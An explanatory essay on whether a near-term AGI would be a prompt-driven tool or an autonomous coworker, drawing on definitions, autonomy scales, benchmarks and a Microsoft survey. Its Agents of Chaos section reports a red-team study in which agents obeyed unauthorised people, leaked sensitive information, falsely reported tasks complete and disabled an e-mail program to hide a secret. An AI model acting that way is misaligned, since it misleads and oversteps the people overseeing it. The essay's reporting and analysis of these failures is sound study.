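# Would a near-term AGI be a prompt-driven tool or an autonomous coworker?

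## What is being asked when people ask whether AGI will be a tool or a coworker?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing, calculation, programming and planning. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AGI may come within reach in the next decade or less.

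People who expect AGI soon disagree about what it would be. Some expect a much better version of today's generative models, which are trained networks that produce text, code or images in response to an input. Such a system would answer almost any question, then do nothing until asked another. Others expect a system more like a new member of staff, which would hold a job, remember what happened last month and start work without being asked. Part of this disagreement is about the technology, but a good deal of it arises because people define AGI differently, or because one person is talking about a trained network and another about a product built on it.

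### Definitions that answer the question in advance

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that only answers typed questions and leaves people to act on the answers is not AGI, because it is not highly autonomous. This holds even if its legal, medical and engineering answers are better than any professional's. Anyone who adopts the definition has therefore ruled out a prompt-driven AGI before examining any actual system.

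In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive abilities instead of jobs. A system qualifies if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and they propose to test for this much as psychologists test people. They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The list has ten components, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%.

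None of the ten components covers noticing that something needs doing and starting on it. Planning is included under reasoning, but it means working out the steps towards a specific goal, and a user can supply the goal. So a system that did nothing until prompted could in principle score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

One part of their definition, however, favours the coworker. A tenth of the score is for storing new long-term memories, and GPT-5 got zero on it. One of the memory tests is whether a system keeps to a person's preferences and corrections over time without a reminder. A chatbot that forgets each conversation when it ends therefore cannot score above 90%. A system with the full score would have the memory that people expect of a colleague, but it might still never start a task on its own.

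The wording varies even within OpenAI. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* speaks only of systems "generally smarter than humans". The term was unsettled from the beginning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which included "autonomous self-control" in its description of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises a definition from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans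 can do". His definition leaves open whether the system may wait for instructions.

For such cases, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes checking whether the definition states that autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded, or a matter of degree. Any of these answers is acceptable, but a definition that gives none leaves it unclear whether prompted performance counts. Aguilera Briones gives the Charter only a middling mark because it leaves its position on autonomy unstated. That reading overlooks the words "highly autonomous", although those words do not specify how much autonomy is enough or whether the system must choose its own goals.

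Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, leaving autonomy out of the definition. They then ask whether such a system has to be "agentic", and answer that in theory it does not, but that economic pressure pushes developers towards autonomy anyway. Because their definition doesn't include autonomy, this is a forecast that one can dispute rather than something true by definition.

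### How a model becomes an agent

A generative model takes an input, called the prompt, and produces an output. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the prompt into standing instructions ("act as a helpful assistant"), information about the current situation, such as the conversation so far, and the task itself. The whole prompt has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The model can't use anything outside the window unless it learned that information in training. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one.

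Weber writes that a large language model (LLM), a generative model for text, "cannot act; it can only produce text." To act in the world, the model needs a scaffold, the software that runs it, supplies it with tools and stores its notes. Some researchers call this a "harness."

Suppose the owner of a bookshop asks which supplier has raised its prices most since last year. A chatbot on its own has only the question and what it learned in training. Neither includes the invoices, so the best it can do is explain how to compare them or ask for them. Now suppose the same model runs in a loop.

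1. The owner types the same question. The scaffold places it in the context, together with standing instructions and a description of each available tool: one that lists files, one that opens a file, one that does arithmetic.
2. The model produces text. This time the text is a tool call, a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. Here it asks for a list of the files in the invoices folder.
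3. The scaffold runs the call. This happens outside the model. The surrounding software holds the passwords and the working code, as Weber points out, and the model supplies only the request.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a few hundred file names, to the context.
5. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer context. The output is another tool call, to open some of the invoices, and the cycle repeats. If a file turns out to be damaged, the error message goes into the context too, and the next output can be a different attempt.
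6. The loop stops when the model's output is an answer and contains no further tool call. It can also stop because the scaffold has reached a preset limit, "such as a maximum number of iterations" in the words that AI Hero's *building effective agents* quotes from guidance by the AI company Anthropic.

A generative model in such a loop is an agent. The model's own output determines what comes next and when the job is finished, so the number of rounds is not fixed beforehand. Anthropic likewise uses "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and calls a system a workflow if programmers set the path in code. Weber uses "agent" more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Because usage varies, a claim that a firm runs hundreds of agents may not mean much.

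The same model in the bookshop finds the supplier when it has the loop and gives advice when it doesn't. Burnell and colleagues find this awkward for measuring intelligence, because a model's score depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose its inner workings, its parts may not be separable, and a test of the model alone would not show how the deployed system performs.

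To the owner, the agent is also still a tool, because it started when she asked, returned a result and stopped. A developer can instead have a timer or an incoming e-mail start the software. Weber describes office platforms that already do this, running unattended to summarise messages and route them to the right member of staff. Few people would call a mail sorter a colleague. It has some autonomy, because it proceeds without approval, but no initiative, because somebody else decided that mail needs sorting.

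### The two pictures

In the first picture, AGI is a present-day chatbot with arbitrarily good answers, and people use it as they use chatbots now. A person still decides what to ask, judges the reply and acts on it. The system may run an agent loop for hours, but only to complete a task a person gave it, and it stops when the task is done.

The coworker is given a role rather than a single task. It has accounts and a calendar, knows whom to ask about a particular contract, and remembers why last year's new pricing scheme failed. It points out that an insurance policy is about to lapse before anyone else has thought of it. It is better at the job after six months than in its first week. A firm could take on such a drop-in remote worker without redesigning the work around it.

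Most existing systems fall somewhere between a tool and a coworker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, describe a progression from chatbots that answer in a single pass, to models that reason at length before answering, to agents that use tools, and then to systems with a persistent workspace. The workspace holds files, a browser, logs and permissions that outlast any one request, and the system adds reusable procedures called "skills". The paper is a survey with a thesis, and the word "colleague" in its title overstates what it describes, since it also lists errors that pile up over long tasks and memory that often depends on a temporary context window. A scale by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), classifies systems by role instead. As a "consultant", an AI does substantial work "but only when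 invoked by a human"; as a "collaborator", it shares in setting goals; as an "expert", it drives the interaction while the human gives guidance. The dispute about AGI is largely over whether the first such system will go beyond the consultant role.

People were debating this question before general AI tools or agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative to AI that acts on goals. The chatbots that reached the public a decade later looked a lot like tools. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the "drop-in remote worker", and the following year OpenAI released o3, a model it had trained to search the web and use tools while reasoning. By 2026 companies were selling agents that have their own cloud computer and stored memory and keep running between a user's messages.

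### Model, product and permission

"Will AGI be a tool or a coworker?" can be a question about the trained model, the product a developer builds on it, or what people permit the product to do. These questions have different answers and need different evidence. Someone who says the system only predicts text is describing the model. A programmer who says it worked on her code all night is describing a product, and a bank manager who says it will never approve a loan is describing what it is permitted to do, so all three can be right.

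*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that can vary while the model stays the same. It takes one model that can operate a computer and one user request, and sketches five product designs that require different amounts of user involvement. The designs are illustrative and were not tested in an experiment. Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability, and suggest that higher levels of autonomy come as capability advances. The two views can be reconciled, because a model's capability limits how autonomous a product can be, but developers can still choose to build a less autonomous one.

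The clearest account of permission is *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil. They give every AI system two ratings, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the organisation authorises it to do. They compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task alone and still need a signature first. The permission scale has five levels. At the lowest, "hands on", the software acts only when a person calls it. In the middle, "eyes on", it carries out whole workflows under supervision, and someone must approve its actions or be able to reverse or mitigate them. At the top, "mind off", people set policies and the system makes the decisions. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lower three levels, and they describe a data-engineering agent of their own that they rated as highly capable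 but deliberately held to a lower level of permission. This is one firm's scheme, and its capability rating does not separate the model from its scaffold. But it shows that a system capable of working as a coworker can still be authorised to act only as a tool.

The essay *AGI is not a milestone*, written in 2025 when o3 came out, makes a similar distinction and draws a stronger conclusion from it. It defines capability as a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to. The essay concludes that people can keep AI a tool at any level of capability. It also objects to the Charter's definition, arguing that outperforming humans at most jobs is a fact about the world rather than about the machine. For example, even a very capable AI cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets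 it run large experiments on patients.

The layers affect one another. Because OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, the model now does some of what a scaffold used to do, which makes the model and the product harder to separate. Withholding permission to act also has limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions, in a world that persists from one question to the next, is already a restricted agent whose actions are text. Even if its only objective is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the people who read its answers more predictable, because its predictions would then come true more often.

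## What would a system have to do to count as a worker?

A firm expects a bookkeeper not only to answer questions about bookkeeping correctly, but also to close the accounts every month, remember which supplier sends the wrong invoices, and speak up when a figure looks odd. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz proposed a similar test, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adopts it as a goal for AI. A computer team member passes if it behaves so well, over the long term and in changing conditions, that "people on the team will not notice that it is not human".

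That test is demanding but crude. A system could fail it for reasons unrelated to work, such as never taking a holiday, and the failure would not show which part of the job it couldn't do. Splitting the job into abilities and checking for each one separately is more informative.

| Ability | What an observer would see | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Taking initiative | It starts useful work that nobody requested or scheduled | Sending a report every Monday because someone set a timer |
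| Carrying a role | Six weeks after one briefing, the work is still getting done | Finishing a single long task |
| Remembering | It applies a correction from March to a similar case in May, without a reminder | Saving notes that it never opens |
| Improving with experience | It needs fewer corrections in the third month than in the first, including on new cases | A better model arriving from the developer |
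| Checking its own work | It finds and fixes its errors before anyone else sees them | Writing that it has checked |
| Knowing when to ask | Its questions concern the cases it would have got wrong | Asking before every step |
| Coordinating | It gets what it needs from several people and notices when their accounts conflict | Sending each of them an e-mail |
| Answering for a result | It follows up until the outcome is right | Reporting that the task is complete |

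An employer could check all of these from e-mails, logs and finished work, without settling whether the system understands anything. But most of them take weeks to show, and benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks researchers use, rarely run that long. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work across business departments, gives the agent a fresh database for every task, so nothing it does in one task affects the next. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) notes that real audits involve weeks of requests to several parties, which its own tasks don't yet include.

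A system's own report is poor evidence that it has checked its work. In one *OfficePrism* task, an agent had to look up when three employees' contracts expired and file a ticket listing only those that ended before 31 December 2025. It found the right people, retrieved all three dates and recovered when the software rejected one of its entries. Its answer was fluent and confident, but contained a reasoning error that was not apparent from the wording. To catch such cases, the benchmark scores the state of the database as well as the written answer.

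Knowing when to ask may matter more as models improve. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. When the Claude and GPT agents got the final calculations wrong, the cause was misread instructions or poor professional judgment in 85% of attempts, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet in only 13%. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer construction errors than the weaker agents, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Asking the client a short question might have prevented some of these errors, but only if the agent had recognised the need to ask.

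Remembering is also easy to confuse with improving. A system that stores the note "the landlord bills quarterly" and later reads it back has remembered something, but it has improved only if it also gets better, by whatever method, at cases it has no note for.

### What the published scales measure

Most published scales for AI agents rank autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does this by the role left to the user. In its five designs, the request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

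1. As an operator, the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, and summarises a report when the user asks.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the plan and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. As a consultant, the user gives direction and preferences while the agent does the research. The user can comment on the draft but can't edit it.
4. As an approver, the user supplies passwords, signs off on consequential steps and otherwise stays out of the way.
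5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

These names describe the person, whereas in the scale by Morris and colleagues the "consultant" was the AI.

The paper also proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a preset success rate, it tries again with a user who can give approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Its level depends on the least help it needs to pass. The test is practical, and an employer could run something similar by logging each time staff have to step in. But the test is somewhat at odds with the paper's view of autonomy as a design decision, because a more capable agent would pass with less help and so receive a higher level. The result would also depend on the tasks, since an agent that files receipts unaided may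 need constant help with a tax return.

Mirsky's scale, which is modeled on the levels for self-driving cars, runs from L0 to L5. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at L0, and a grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at L1. A robotic vacuum cleaner is at L2, because it cleans a room by itself but needs a person when it meets a new obstacle. At L3 the system decides when to hand over, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if it bleeds unexpectedly. At L4 the system works continuously within limits, and a person can override it. Mirsky's example of L5 is a digital agronomist that runs planting, irrigation and harvesting and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

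Mirsky assumes that a system above L0 has a "persistent mission", a goal that outlasts any single instruction. A good teammate will therefore sometimes refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to step in front of a car. A bookkeeper whose goal is accurate accounts would refuse to record the owner's holiday as a business trip.

Scales differ, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale adapted from the organisation Interface EU. An L2 agent proposes each action for a person to approve, while an L4 agent carries out complex goals from start to finish. *ASTELD* rates OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as L2 by design but L4 in practice for the many users who choose "allow always" when it asks for approval.

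### Why the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rank at L2

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) also used OpenClaw and arrived at L2, but on Mirsky's scale and for a different reason. They set up six agents, four running the model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer that ran day and night, files for storing memories, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them by chat and e-mail, and many tried to make them misbehave.

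The paper describes eleven cases in which things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and got stuck in wasteful loops. Several reported that they had finished a job when the state of the computer showed they had not. One agent, in a dispute about keeping a secret, had no tool for deleting an e-mail, so it disabled its entire e-mail program. It did not reliably verify that the secret was gone.

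Shapira and colleagues place the agents at L2 because they could do sub-tasks alone, such as sending e-mail and managing files, but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. L3 requires a system to monitor its own limits and hand over in time, and getting stuck and waiting does not count. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the rating is unlikely to rest on a misreading of the scale. It is still a judgment rather than a measurement. The study was exploratory, and a successful attack shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The agents did sometimes refer a suspicious message to their owners, but they did not do so consistently, and an employer who trusts a worker to ask is relying mostly on that consistency.

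### Autonomy without initiative

The same experiment shows that a system can have a lot of autonomy but hardly any initiative. By default, OpenClaw wakes each agent every half hour with a prompt to go through a checklist and handle anything that needs attention. The agents could edit the checklist, so an agent could have given itself a list of steps towards a goal and worked through them over several days. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents very rarely did this and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

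Faulty scheduling software may be part of the explanation, because tasks often failed to start. But after an update fixed some of the faults, the researchers still did not see the agents organise their own work unprompted. Permission and a timer were evidently not enough to produce initiative in these models, which date from early 2026. Later models may behave differently.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) treats autonomy and initiative as separate design choices and arranges them in a grid. Weiss sketches example workflows but does not test which works best.

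| | Waits for a person to start it | Starts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Instruction: a chatbot answers questions one at a time | Assistance: software in a text editor comments on claims as the writer adds them |
| High autonomy | Delegation: a chain of agents extracts data from a stack of research papers | Co-creation: agents propose themes in a body of text and a person revises them |

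The text editor's assistant comments without being asked but decides nothing, since the writer can ignore every comment. The paper-reading agents, by contrast, may work for hours without supervision but start only when someone gives them the papers.

A scale of autonomy alone can't capture this difference. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even at the highest level, where the user can only watch, the agent is carrying out someone else's request. Yet an agent at the lowest level may offer suggestions unasked. An agent could therefore reach the top of the scale and still be a prompt-driven tool that runs for a very long time.

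An employer could test initiative by planting a problem that nobody mentions, such as a duplicate invoice, and counting how often the system raises it. The employer would also have to count false alarms, because a system that queries every invoice would catch the duplicate too.

### Three month-ends at a bookshop

The differences are clearer in a recurring job. Suppose the bookshop owner needs her accounts closed at the end of January, February and March. Closing a month involves matching the shop's records to its bank statement, recording bills and sales, comparing the totals with earlier months, and entering costs that belong to the month even if no money was paid that month. In January the shop pays its landlord £6,000, which covers rent until the end of March. Each month's accounts should therefore include £2,000 of rent, although the bank statements for February and March will show none.

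With a chatbot, the owner copies in the January payments and asks what to do with the £6,000. The chatbot explains how to spread the cost and drafts the entries, and she types them into her accounting software. In February she starts again, and if she doesn't mention the rent, the chatbot's context won't include it and February's profit will come out £2,000 too high. She has to notice that the month has ended, gather the documents, spot anything unusual, enter the figures and check them.

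A task agent with access to the accounts does most of the work between her request and her final check. She tells it to close January, and it opens the bank statement, finds the lease, posts the entries and returns a summary. In February it may do better than the chatbot even without a memory, because January's accounts contain £4,000 of prepaid rent, which a careful agent will find. But it loses anything she explained only in conversation. She still has to start each month's work, answer questions and check the result.

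In mid-2026, AI bookkeeping still needed substantial checking. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks written by experienced accountants and set in ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% fully right on at least one. This is a strict standard, since tasks averaged almost fourteen criteria and a model had to meet all of them, but an owner signing her accounts might reasonably want it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model might find a discrepancy early on and then omit it from the final entry. Giving the models a scaffold built for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on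 average, which suggests that better software around the model would not remove the need for a reviewer.

Each of these tests shows an invented company at a single month-end, so it covers only the equivalent of the first month of a year. An earlier benchmark by the research team Penrose covered a full year of a real software company's books. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants', according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, but the researchers qualified this result for later months.

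An always-on agent, which keeps running between messages, could do the same job. On 1 February it starts without a message from the owner, because she set it up that way in January. It reads in its notes that the rent is paid until March, posts February's £2,000, and e-mails the shop manager about a delivery that has no invoice. The owner approves unusual entries and reviews the accounts. She also has to review the notes, because a mistake in them can carry over into later months. If the agent wrote in January that the £6,000 covered six months, the rent entries for all three months will be wrong but consistent with one another.

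A full worker would close the January books in much the same way, perhaps after asking about the lease. By March it would have noticed that one publisher's invoices always come late and arranged to get them earlier. It would read in the landlord's latest letter that the rent is going up, work out that the shop will be short of cash in May, and tell the owner in time to act. The owner would spend less time on the March books than she did on January's. She would still decide whether to move to cheaper premises and would still sign the accounts, as she would with a human bookkeeper.

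All four could produce identical accounts for January. Someone who judged them on that month's output could tell the chatbot from the worker only by how busy the owner had been.

### What people want from an AI colleague

The full worker in this example is not necessarily what people want. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, studied this at Microsoft. They interviewed 22 employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities, from relevant knowledge to patience. In July and August 2026, 732 more employees rated how important the qualities were in a human co-worker, and another 802 rated the same qualities, in the same words, for an AI. To keep the survey short, each person rated only part of the list, on a scale from "detrimental" to "essential".

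Answers for humans and AI differed substantially on 37 of the 75 qualities. Respondents asked more of AI on 19, including up-to-date knowledge of the field, openness about sources and uncertainty, and willingness to disagree. They asked more of humans on the other 18, including ownership of the work and accountability for it. The highest-scoring group of qualities for AI was "The Safe Pair of Hands", which combines skill and sound judgment with keeping track of the task and following through. For humans it was "The Explorer", which covers curiosity and continued learning.

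Seventeen qualities were contested for AI, meaning that clearly more than a tenth of respondents called each one unimportant or harmful. Ten concerned warmth and recognition, such as empathy and friendliness. The other seven included proactivity and taking genuine ownership, which closely match two abilities in the table above, taking initiative and answering for a result. One employee complained that an AI "took action prematurely" and left a mess to clear up. In 59% of their explanations for rating AI low on ownership and related qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people.

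The survey covered one technology company, about a tenth of those invited replied, and most respondents already used AI several times a day. Choudhuri and colleagues recorded what respondents said they wanted, which may differ from what they would accept from a system that had proved reliable. Many of the objections to proactivity were about AI exceeding its authority, and they might fade if it stopped doing so. The objection to AI taking ownership is less likely to fade, because for many respondents it was a matter of principle.

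### Does a useful AI have to be a worker?

One could object that "worker" is a human category and that a useful machine need not fit it. A dishwasher is useful even though it doesn't wash dishes the way a person does. An AI system might reconcile the accounts of ten thousand shops overnight without having a role in any of them, and be worth more than a colleague. One of the Microsoft respondents wrote of AI, "I just need it to do the tasks I ask". Choudhuri and colleagues also cite critics who argue that the language of teamwork can hide the human labour behind AI systems and lead people to credit machines with work that humans did.

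Some of the abilities in the table do reflect human limitations. New employees improve with experience partly because they arrive knowing little about the firm. An AI that could read every document on its first day would have less to learn. One of the Microsoft interviewees said they would expect an AI with access to their files to do that reading, but would not expect it of a person. Much coordination also consists of asking colleagues for information that a well-connected system could look up.

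The objection works well against Grosz's test, and against any demand that an AI be friendly or pass for human. It is weaker against the rest of the table, because the job itself requires most of those abilities. Whoever closes the March accounts needs to know what happened to the rent in January, whether they are a person, a program or some combination. If the AI doesn't keep track of it, the owner must do so or buy other software that does. A system that lacks one of the abilities may still be very useful, but somebody else has to do that part of the work, and an estimate of how much labour the system replaces should account for their labour.

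Answering for a result is the part of being a worker that is hardest to separate from being human. A machine could persist with a task, such as chasing a late payment until the money arrives. But answering for a result also means bearing the consequences if the accounts are false. A firm can dismiss or sue a bookkeeper, and she has reasons to care about both. Switching off software has no comparable effect, so the consequences fall on its owner or vendor however well it works.

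An AGI could be a worker, but it doesn't have to be. Comparing a system with a human employee is fair when someone claims to have built a drop-in remote worker, because such a worker would have to fill existing jobs, which firms designed for people.

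## Why might an AGI that arrives soon still be a tool that answers prompts?

The form of the first AGI will depend on how developers build it and how organisations use it. People who expect a tool argue that developers already know how to build models that respond to prompts, and that such models seem to have no purposes of their own. They also argue that general ability could come as a collection of separate services, and that organisations are slow to hand over work, whatever the technology can do.

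### A short wait leaves little time for a new method

One argument starts from the date:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. That is too little time for researchers to discover a different method and turn it into a leading system.
3. So AGI will be a more capable version of the systems that exist now.
4. The systems that exist now answer prompts.
5. So AGI will answer prompts.

According to the inheritance argument, an AGI that arrives soon would still answer prompts because it would inherit its form from the systems before it. This looked persuasive in early 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Language models already came close to human performance on a wide range of tasks and kept improving as developers made them larger. Add-ons such as web search seemed likely to fill many of the gaps. Companies also had good reason to pay for further progress, because a model that can do half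 of someone's work is worth far more than one that can do a tenth. Anyone who accepted all this could picture AGI as ChatGPT's text box with much better answers.

The fourth premise is outdated. In 2023 the leading systems were chat models, which developers had trained to predict text and then adjusted to give helpful replies. Two years later OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to search the web and use tools. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as answering a question that takes several searches, and software scores the result. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely, so nobody has to show the model the right steps. By 2026 developers were training models this way on long jobs, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. The premises that suggested a chatbot in 2023 therefore now suggest that a near-term AGI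 would be an agent.

The leading systems also changed form quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and o3 less than two and a half years later, in April 2025, and both use the same broad kind of neural network. The second premise may be right about fundamentally new methods, but in a few years developers can change how they train a model and what software they put around it, and those changes can turn a chatbot into an agent.

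In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine such an inherited AGI as a future system with the same design as o3 but much more competent. It could find any fact online, however obscure, and download and run whatever code a task needs. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this system would play at a superhuman level by downloading and running a chess program. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would arguably count as AGI under some common definitions, but they also expect it to fail at many real-world tasks. It could not learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it, and learning from experience matters a good deal for holding a job.

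If AGI also has the lack of initiative seen in *Agents of Chaos*, it will still be a prompt-driven tool rather than a coworker, though one that people give very long tasks.

### What if AGI needs a different method?

Some researchers reject the third premise of the inheritance argument. They expect that language models will never reach AGI at any size, and that AGI will come from a method closer to how the brain learns.

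The main evidence for this view is that a person can think of a business, found it and build it into a large company without another kind of intelligence assigning the tasks, and AI systems can't. Human brains all have roughly the same design, and evolution did not prepare them for accountancy or rocket engineering. So a way of learning almost anything exists, but nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce it. Language models, on this view, get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which gives them a fast start but leaves them dependent on what people have already worked out. A person who has never run a bookshop can take one over and learn, but to teach a language model to do it, developers might collect records from hundreds of shops or build a simulated shop for it to practise in.

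A system that learned like that would resemble a worker from the beginning. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is near, because most of the reasons for expecting it soon come from progress in language models. Those reasons are much weaker if the models are a dead end. Neuroscientists have also studied the brain for decades without agreeing on how its cortex learns. People who raise the objection reply that a discovery can be simple in hindsight and still come late and without warning. They add that a small research group can now afford, by rough estimates, as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. This makes a sudden breakthrough possible but doesn't help predict when one will happen.

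The same belief about methods can also support the tool picture. *Retiring “AGI”*, an essay by an AI researcher, separates "economic automation" from human-like minds that learn continually and set their own goals. It compares the first to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which knows more than any member of the crew but has no goals. The essay argues that such systems will transform work but will not grow into human-like minds, which need a different design and may appear by the mid-2030s. On this view, AGI defined by the work it can do would arrive first as a tool, because an autonomous worker needs a new method. Someone who reserves the word for human-like minds could accept all the same predictions about the technology but would say that AGI had not yet arrived.

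### Does a generative model have goals of its own?

Another argument concerns what training puts into a model:

1. A generative model learns to predict what comes next, not to bring anything about.
2. So it has no goals that last from one prompt to the next. Any goal in its output comes from the prompt.
3. An AGI made from such a model will have no lasting goals either.
4. So it will wait for people to supply them.

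A language model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Software compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model to make that word more likely. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for changing the world. If the prompt is the opening of a landlord's letter about overdue rent, the model continues the demand, but it argues the tenant's side just as well when the prompt is the tenant's reply, because the landlord's goal came from the text of the first prompt.

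A trained network can generate a character who plans and schemes without having that character's aims, much as the laws of motion govern both a falling rock and a hunting owl without having the owl's goal. The same network can generate many characters, even in one story, and some of them will want opposite things.

Genewein and colleagues warn that a pure predictor has an incentive to make its readers more predictable, which seems to conflict with this picture, but that incentive depends on how developers train the system. A model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot change the passages it has to predict, so training does not reward it for influencing anyone. The incentive appears if training also covers what people do after reading its answers.

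If goals come from the prompt, much depends on what instructions people give the model and what happens to its output. A model whose output only appears as text on a screen can do less harm than the same model connected to software that runs any code it produces. The same model can also behave very differently when told to be a careful assistant than when told to play a criminal.

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares intelligence with physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The strength belongs to the driver and machine together, and the driver decides where the load goes. Barak thinks a model that predicts text can supply intelligence in the same way, because people can phrase almost any problem as a prediction. For example, they could give it the past year's physics papers and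 ask for the next one.

It is less clear whether prediction alone can produce an AGI. Predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it did, so the task does not limit a model to the human level, even though people wrote the text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a small example. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder, and for large numbers no model will manage it. Models may still stop improving for other reasons. If they stop short of AGI, developers will have to add some other kind of training, and this is where the argument about goals is weakest.

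### Training for results changes the argument

People who made this argument already worried in 2023 that it was mostly true of models trained only to predict, and that a fairly small amount of further training could make it false. Reinforcement learning is that kind of training. It rewarded o3 for completing tasks rather than for matching a text. Retrying after an error and finding a way around an obstacle both help a model complete tasks, so this training makes them more likely. The first premise is therefore no longer true of the leading models as a whole.

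Barak had already accepted that developers can turn a predictor into an agent through further training or through the prompt, but he estimated that 99.9% of the computing power for such an agent would still go into the predictor. Training by prediction is easier because the text already exists, while an agent has to act and then wait to see what happens. His estimate was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. The share of computing power is also the wrong measure of whether an AGI would be a tool or a coworker, because a small amount of training could determine how a system uses the abilities it gained from a much larger amount.

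Barak argued that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, and that many different agents, human or artificial, could use the same intelligent tool, which he compared to a forklift. He did not claim that AGI must remain a tool, and he told readers who objected that people need not always stay in the loop and that agents would have their uses. One commenter accepted most of this but pointed out that predictors are very easy to turn into agents and that competition encourages companies to do it. Barak's view is close to the commenter's on that point. The forklift comparison shows that a highly intelligent tool is possible, but people may still turn it into an agent.

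Two agents that do the same job equally well could differ greatly in how easy they are to redirect, depending on where their goal-directed behaviour comes from. This matters to developers who want a tool. If the scaffold supplies the goal, the goal is a sentence that someone can read, change or delete. The model's written plans are readable too, although they may not describe everything that affects its behaviour. If training for results has produced the behaviour, it is spread across billions of numbers inside the network, which nobody can simply read.

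Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to produce goals that outlast a task. A model rewarded in training for completing assigned tasks may pursue them very persistently but do nothing without one. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* seemed to behave this way. So the second premise may still be roughly right about what happens between tasks, which is when initiative matters.

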